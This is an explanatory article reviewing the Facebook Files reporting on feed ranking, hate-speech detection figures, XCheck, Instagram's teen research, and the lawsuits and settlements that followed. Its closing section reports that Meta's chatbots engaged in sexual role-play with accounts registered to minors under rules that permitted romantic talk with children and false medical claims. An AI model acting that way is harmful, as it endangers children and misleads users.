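Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, with 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' normal ranking with five alternatives, whose changes included promoting constructive posts, demoting toxic ones and adding news from credible outlets. When pooled, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

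That study also gives a rough idea of how much Stepanov's proposal might have reduced the time people spent on Facebook. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, or about 22 seconds, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Even a small loss matters to a company that sells attention, and Zuckerberg's condition was about MSI rather than time. Still, the figures suggest that Facebook could have made its feed less hostile with only a small loss of active time. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarisation if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people who post would then have a reason to write differently. This is plausible and matches what the Polish party told Facebook, but the experiment could not test it.

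None of these field experiments varied the points for comments and reshares. The closest test was a controlled experiment run off the live platforms. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports that rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together made audiences more polarised. The evidence for the Journal's central claim, that MSI encouraged people to post angrier material, therefore still comes mostly from Facebook's own research and the testimony of publishers and political parties. The claim that Facebook's algorithm made the public much more polarised has considerably less support.

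### The TikTok test

Facebook's points depended on actions such as commenting. The Journal used automated accounts to test how quickly TikTok could learn users' interests without such actions. In July 2021, the Journal reported that TikTok had identified many accounts' interests in less than two hours, and some in under 40 minutes. Reporters had programmed one account to linger on videos about sadness. After it had seen 224 videos over about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it were about sadness or depression.

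TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than the accounts did. But this does not explain the speed of the process, and a person in a low mood may behave more like that account than TikTok implied. Unlike the experiments on Facebook and X, the test had no human participants, so it cannot show how the videos affected viewers.

### How much hate speech the software removed

Facebook used one set of AI systems to rank posts, which determined how widely they spread, and another to catch posts that broke its rules. In November 2018 Zuckerberg wrote that by the end of 2019 Facebook expected to have trained the second set to detect "the vast majority of problematic content". The Journal reported in October 2021 that these systems were nowhere near that goal.

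In mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts that generated just 2% of hate speech views on Facebook, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried the opening of the Journal's article. He doubted that Facebook would ever have "a model that captures even a majority of integrity harms" and thought 10–20% was the most it could expect in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3–5%. The team's estimate for violence and incitement was 0.6%. The Journal described this as a share of rule-breaking content, while Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) described it as a share of views.

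To make such estimates, Facebook ran its software on a sample of posts and had human moderators check the results. The software sometimes labelled cockfights as car crashes, and mistook mass shooters' livestreams for videos of paintball games or trips through a car wash. In Afghanistan, where Facebook had no dictionary of slurs in the local languages, the company estimated that it identified 0.23% of hate speech.

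In public, Facebook preferred to cite its proactive detection rate, which the company's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) defines as the share of removed hate speech that Facebook found before a user reported it. The rate rose from 23.6% at the end of 2017 to close to 98%. Because it leaves out posts that Facebook never removed, it can be very high while most hate speech stays up.

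Suppose 10,000 posts break the hate speech rules. Facebook removes 400 of them, of which its software found 392 first and users reported 8. The proactive detection rate is 392 out of 400, or 98%, but Facebook has removed only 4% of the posts that break the rules. (Facebook's internal estimates count views instead of posts, so they would match this 4% exactly only if every post had the same audience.) If Facebook makes reporting harder, so that its software still finds 392 posts but users report only 4, the proactive rate rises to 99%, although the software is no better and Facebook has removed fewer posts.

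In 2019 Facebook added steps to its reporting process and cut the time that human reviewers spent on complaints about hate speech, which made its software look more successful. One employee admitted, "We may have moved the needle too far", and Stone said the company had since removed some of the obstacles. Facebook made these changes partly to save money. Human review of hate speech cost $104 million in 2019, Ars Technica reported, and three quarters of that went on responding to users' reports.

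Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied on the company's website in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021). He wrote that Facebook judged itself by prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking posts. For hate speech this was about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000, down by almost half in nine months. He said that counting removals ignored posts that Facebook showed to fewer people because its software flagged them as possible violations, but without enough confidence to delete them. The next month, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021* (Rosen, 2021) reported a further fall and announced an audit by the accounting firm EY. EY found in 2022 that Facebook had calculated its figures fairly.

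Rosen's defence is partly right. Hiding a post from most people without deleting it reduces the number of people it can hurt, and the Journal's percentages do not capture this. He also conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". But Zuckerberg's 2018 prediction was about detection, so prevalence figures cannot show that it came true. A worldwide average can also hide a very bad situation in a country such as Afghanistan. And accounts went unpunished when Facebook only reduced the reach of their posts. One data scientist calculated in 2020 that if Facebook missed 95% of hate speech, a group might have to break the rules 100 times to collect the five strikes that counted against it.

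### Special treatment for prominent users

Facebook did not apply its normal enforcement to some accounts, even when it noticed what they posted. A program called XCheck, or cross check, began as a quality check on actions against celebrities, politicians and journalists. By 2020 it covered at least 5.8 million users, according to the Journal's report as quoted by Media Matters, a liberal advocacy group. That figure includes everyone on the list, many of whom may never have broken a rule. Some were exempt from all enforcement, and Cheddar's *Facebook Oversight Board Reviewing XCheck System for VIPs* repeated the Journal's finding that many had posted harassment or incitement that would normally lead to penalties.

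An internal review called the system "not publicly defensible", DIGIT reported. Facebook said it had found the problems itself and was redesigning the program, but denied running "two systems of justice", according to Fox Business' *Facebook denies having '2 systems of justice' for users*. In October 2021 the Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, complained that the company had not been forthcoming enough, according to KQED's *The Facebook Papers: What you need to know about the trove of insider documents*. In December 2022 the board concluded that the program served Meta's business interests more than its stated commitment to human rights. It also found that decisions on posts by users in the program took more than five days on average, and harmful posts could stay up during that time. Meta agreed to adopt most of the board's recommendations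 at least in part.

### Enforcement since January 2025

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would narrow its automated scanning to focus on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, Meta would generally wait for a user's report. It would also require more confidence before deleting a post and drop most of the measures that reduced the reach of suspected violations. Kaplan said that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and ended its fact-checking program in the US.

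The 2021 documents mainly criticised the software for missing too much, while Kaplan complained that it removed too much. Both can be true, since software can miss most violations and still be wrong about many of the posts it deletes. Meta was giving up much of the demotion that Rosen had said the Journal overlooked. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 said that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by about half. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March, and the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These are small increases over a single quarter. A comparison of hate speech before and after the change would be harder to interpret, because Meta now allows some posts that it used to count as violations.

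## Instagram's research on teenagers, Facebook's rebuttal and what followed

The Facebook Files article with the largest consequences was about Instagram, the photo-sharing app that Facebook bought in 2012. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported on 14 September that the company had spent three years studying how the app affected young users and had repeatedly found that it harmed a sizable share of them, most notably teenage girls. Facebook also had a commercial reason to keep teenagers on Instagram. About 22 million of them logged on to it each day in the US, compared with five million on Facebook.

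The researchers ran focus groups, diary studies and online surveys in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers with company data on how long each person spent on Instagram and what they saw there. The studies varied widely in size. *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary of six of the documents by the campaign group Fairplay, describes one study based on a focus group of 15 girls and young women with low self-esteem, plus diaries kept by ten users. Another surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries.

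The researchers concluded that comparing themselves with others harmed people more on Instagram than on rival apps. TikTok centred on performance and Snapchat's joke filters kept attention on the face, while Instagram focused on bodies and lifestyles. They also warned that the Explore page, where an algorithm picks photos and videos, could send users deep into harmful material. Teenagers often told them they felt "addicted" and couldn't stop, even though they knew what they saw was bad for them.

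Facebook had tested one remedy, hiding the number of likes on posts, in a pilot called Project Daisy. In the prototype, people could still see the likes on their own posts, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper based on the internal documents. Employees told Mark Zuckerberg in 2020 that they had seen no change in overall well-being. According to Fairplay's summary, negative comparison fell by about 2%, which may have been too small a change to affect the broader measures. Executives still argued for a launch because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared, and Facebook made hidden likes an option in May 2021. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, admitted publicly that the feature had changed little about how users felt.

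### The percentages and their denominators

The best-known figure comes from a March 2020 presentation, which said that 32% of teen girls reported that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. A 2019 slide stated this more bluntly: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Both figures describe only girls who already had body image issues.

Suppose a survey covers 1,000 girls, of whom 300 have body image problems. If 32% of those 300 say Instagram makes the problems worse, that is 96 girls, or just under a tenth of everyone surveyed. A reader who thought the 32% applied to all the girls would imagine 320. The real share was probably higher than a tenth, because over half the users in the 2019 study reported body image problems. If half of the girls had such problems, about one girl in six would have said Instagram made the problems worse.

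The most alarming figures came from an even smaller subset of respondents. The Journal reported that among teens with suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the US traced them to Instagram. Facebook's notes on the slide explained that the calculation also excluded teens who said none of their problems had started on Instagram, which alone roughly doubled the percentages. Only 16 of the 2,605 teens surveyed, or 0.6%, said their suicidal thoughts had started there, which Facebook rounded up to about 1%. The Journal stated that the figures covered only teens with suicidal thoughts, but did not mention the other exclusion. Fairplay omitted both conditions and wrote that 13% of British teens and 6% of US teens said their desire to kill themselves started on Instagram, which overstates the percentages several times over.

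### Which of Facebook's objections hold

Facebook's head of research replied on 26 September. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, wrote that it was "simply not accurate" that the research showed Instagram to be toxic for teen girls. On 11 of the 12 issues on the slide that the Journal had quoted, more of the girls who struggled with an issue said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Body image was the exception. She gave these figures for five of the issues (for body image and suicidal thoughts, the last column is what remains after the other two):

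| Issue girls said they had | Instagram made it better | No impact | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |

These figures are important context, and the Journal should have given more of it. In Fairplay's summary, the line about one in three girls follows the words "Instagram is more likely to make things better than worse", which the Journal's article does not quote. The article did say, a long way down, that for most teenagers the effects of negative comparison were manageable and that the app's benefits could outweigh them.

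Raychoudhury's complaint about the denominator is weaker. She wrote that the Journal had not said explicitly that the figure covered only girls with body image issues. But she quoted a passage in which the Journal said the slide summarised "research about teen girls who experience the issues". Her complaint applies better to people who repeated the figure without that qualification.

She was right that some of the samples were small. The slide's claim that teens blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression came from focus groups with 40 teenagers, whom Facebook had recruited because they were struggling. The slide called their reaction "unprompted", yet the moderators' guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse. According to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, fewer than 150 teen girls in six countries answered the questions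 behind the body image finding. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the lead of "worse" over "better" could be due to chance.

That objection also undermines Facebook's defence, because the reassuring figures come from the same survey. If fewer than 150 girls are too few to show that Instagram harms body image, similarly small groups can't show that it relieves loneliness. The objection also doesn't apply to the large surveys. In the study of 50,590 people, 37% of all the teen girls surveyed said they often or always saw posts on Instagram that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance. Raychoudhury's post did not address this figure.

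Facebook's best objection is that the surveys don't establish cause. They asked people to judge what Instagram had done to them, and an unhappy teenager may blame the app for a feeling that has other causes. Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, which reproduces the slides, also argues that they are no "smoking gun". The Journal had partly conceded this, reporting that two Facebook researchers said the causality of some findings was unclear and some samples were small. But the title "Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic" implies far more certainty, and none of the documents quoted in the article uses the word "toxic". Facebook's researchers had also used causal language with their colleagues, which the company was now disowning. Its notes call the wording of one such slide title "myopic".

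None of this answers the charge that Facebook withheld the research. In August 2021 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked for the company's studies of young people's mental health. Facebook sent six pages that included none of the studies, and said it kept its research confidential to encourage frank internal discussion. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who had warned Zuckerberg about teenagers' mental health, visited headquarters for a briefing in January 2020. He said nobody there suggested the company had research showing a problem. In May 2021 Mosseri told reporters that the effects on teenagers were probably "quite small".

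Raychoudhury replied that Facebook had discussed the strengths and weaknesses of social media publicly for more than a decade. Instagram's *Using research to improve your experience* described research on the subject as "mixed". But discussing the subject publicly is different from releasing the studies. If the evidence was as uncertain as Facebook said, outside scientists needed the company's data to improve it, as Andrew Przybylski, whose Oxford studies Facebook's executives liked to cite, told the Journal. The Verge's *Facebook says Instagram is not 'toxic for teens,' despite damning WSJ report* noted that Raychoudhury's post ignored the findings on addiction and did not include the underlying data.

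### From the article to the Facebook Papers

Mosseri had told the Journal that Instagram Kids, a planned version for children under 13, was still in development. On 27 September, within two weeks of the article's publication, he paused it. The article was the most likely trigger, since Facebook had continued with the project for months despite objections from state attorneys general in May and a campaign by Fairplay.

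On 29 September, Facebook gave Congress two annotated slide decks of its Instagram research and then released them to the public. Input's *Facebook publishes heavily annotated research on Instagram's toxicity* reports that it did so only after the Journal warned that it would publish the research itself. According to *This is Facebook's internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*, Horwitz said the slides appeared minutes after the Journal had given Facebook an hour's notice. The Journal posted six documents that night, including four that Facebook had not released (Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*, 2021, has the announcement).

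Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety, appeared before a Senate subcommittee the next day. Blumenthal and Blackburn had been pursuing the company since the summer and might have called a hearing without the article, but with it they could question her about Facebook's own slides.

On 3 October Frances Haugen revealed on the television program *60 Minutes* that she had leaked the documents the article relied on. She had worked on Facebook's civic integrity team, copied thousands of pages before leaving in May 2021, and filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, alleging that Facebook had misled investors. On 5 October she testified to the same Senate subcommittee. Haugen said the company's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but put profit first. She asked Congress to force the company to open up its data and to make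 platforms liable for what their ranking algorithms promote, but she opposed breaking Facebook up.

Facebook responded that Frances Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had not worked on child safety. These are fair reasons to doubt her account of what executives intended, but they don't undermine the slides, whose authenticity Facebook did not dispute.

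In a reply to staff that evening, Zuckerberg denied that the company put profit ahead of safety and asked why it would pay for such research if it meant to ignore it. He also warned that attacking companies for studying their own effects would discourage other companies from doing such research. That risk is real, and it is greatest when the public learns of research only through leaks. If every large platform had to disclose its studies, a company that did none would stand out.

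Haugen's lawyers had also given redacted copies of the documents to Congress. The consortium of news organisations obtained these copies and began publishing the Facebook Papers on 22 October. This ended the Journal's almost exclusive access to the documents and let other reporters check its interpretation of them. Three days later, on a call with investors, Zuckerberg described the coverage as a coordinated effort to paint a false picture from selected documents.

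In December the Journal reported that Meta had lobbied against Haugen. Its Washington team told Republicans that she was trying to help Democrats. It warned Democratic staff that Republicans were focused on the company's ban on posts supporting Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three people during unrest in Wisconsin. People in both parties who knew of the effort thought Meta wanted to stop the parties from uniting behind new rules. Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced a children's online safety bill in February 2022. The Senate passed it in 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Lobbying may have contributed to this, though some people also opposed the bill because they feared it would lead to censorship.

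### The states' lawsuits and newly unsealed research

The attorneys general got further than Congress. In November 2021 a bipartisan group announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, say it followed newspaper reports, the first in the Journal. The timing and subject make it likely that the Journal's reporting directly influenced the investigation. The investigation led to a federal lawsuit in 2023, and 29 states were still plaintiffs when it reached trial. The suit also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, an allegation that was not in the Instagram article.

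The litigation revealed research that the Journal's 2021 article had not covered. In November 2025, Horwitz, by then at Reuters, reported on an unsealed filing by school districts suing Meta. The filing described a 2020 study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta ended the project and did not disclose the results. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed.

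Project Mercury is better evidence of cause than the Instagram surveys because the researchers changed people's behavior instead of asking them to guess how the platform affected them. One obvious weakness is that people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do. The study also concerned Facebook rather than Instagram and did not focus on teenagers, and the plaintiffs chose which passages to quote.

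Another internal study, which Horwitz had reported in October 2025, looked at what Instagram showed to 1,149 teenagers. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, posts related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the rest. Meta's researchers could not tell whether the posts made teenagers feel worse or whether unhappy teenagers sought them out.

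### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

Two juries ruled against Meta in the same week of March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors found on 24 March that the company had broken state consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million. The state accused Meta of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the platforms' effects on children's mental health, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). The jury considered specific public statements about safety by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and another executive, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The state argued that these assurances conflicted with internal findings, many of which Meta had kept secret, according to MLex.

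The New Mexico case is the closest any court has come to testing the Journal's best-supported claim, that Facebook's public statements contradicted what its own researchers had told it. The state could bring the case without the article because its investigators had set up accounts posing as children. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people. Meta promised to appeal and said the claims "misrepresent the facts" (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*).

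The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms. It awarded her $6 million, made up of $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta responded that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). By July it had appealed (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). Because the verdict concerned one person, it can't establish how many teenagers Instagram harms, which is the question the surveys left open.

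The states' federal trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August and lasted little more than a week. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta put the total at $18 billion, apparently including a large award for Texas, and said about $5.3 billion depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar payments and safety changes. Even the full $17 billion would average less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The judge approved the deal with the states in her court the same day but raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

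Several of the settlement's terms match the leaked research. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s, a block on overnight use, and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. Instagram's researchers had written in January 2021 that sharing or viewing filtered selfies in stories made people feel worse. Meta must also stop showing under-18s the number of likes. The Project Daisy pilot suggests this will do little on its own, but people in the pilot could still see the likes on their own posts, so a full ban could have a larger effect.

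An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and can take concerns to the attorneys general. Meta may not make misleading statements about its safety features. These terms address the gap between what Meta knows privately and what it tells the public. But the attorney general's list of terms does not include a duty to publish internal research, so outside scientists may have little more access to it than they did in 2021.

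Meta has continued to settle individual cases while denying that it designed its apps to addict young people. In October it reached agreements with two teenagers just before and during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The first school district chosen for trial had also settled. These agreements spare Meta the risk of further verdicts but do not resolve the dispute over cause.

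The largest penalty is the least connected to the Instagram article. On 21 October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case, after jurors found more than 43 million violations of state law. The case arose from the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook data before the 2016 election (Schuettler 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). It also covered misleading statements about misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*), so it overlaps with the Journal's reporting on enforcement. Meta called the suit an attempt to tax speech and said it expected to win on appeal.

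### Horwitz's reporting on Meta's chatbots

Horwitz used similar evidence to investigate Meta's generative AI. In April 2025, while still at the Journal, he reported on test conversations in which Meta's chatbots took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured. TikTok had made a similar objection to the Journal's use of automated accounts in 2021.

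That August, at Reuters, he obtained Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could say. The document was more than 200 pages long, and the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, although it barred them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also let them produce false medical information and help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

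Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them, and said they had been erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation the day after the report appeared. Two weeks later Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or engage them in romantic talk.

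The chatbot rules are stronger evidence than the Instagram slides because they record what Meta had decided to permit. Interpreting the slides requires working out how many teenagers they describe and whether unhappy respondents blamed the wrong thing. The rules can't show how often children had the conversations they permitted. Meta acknowledged that it had enforced its restrictions inconsistently, but declined to give Reuters the revised rules.
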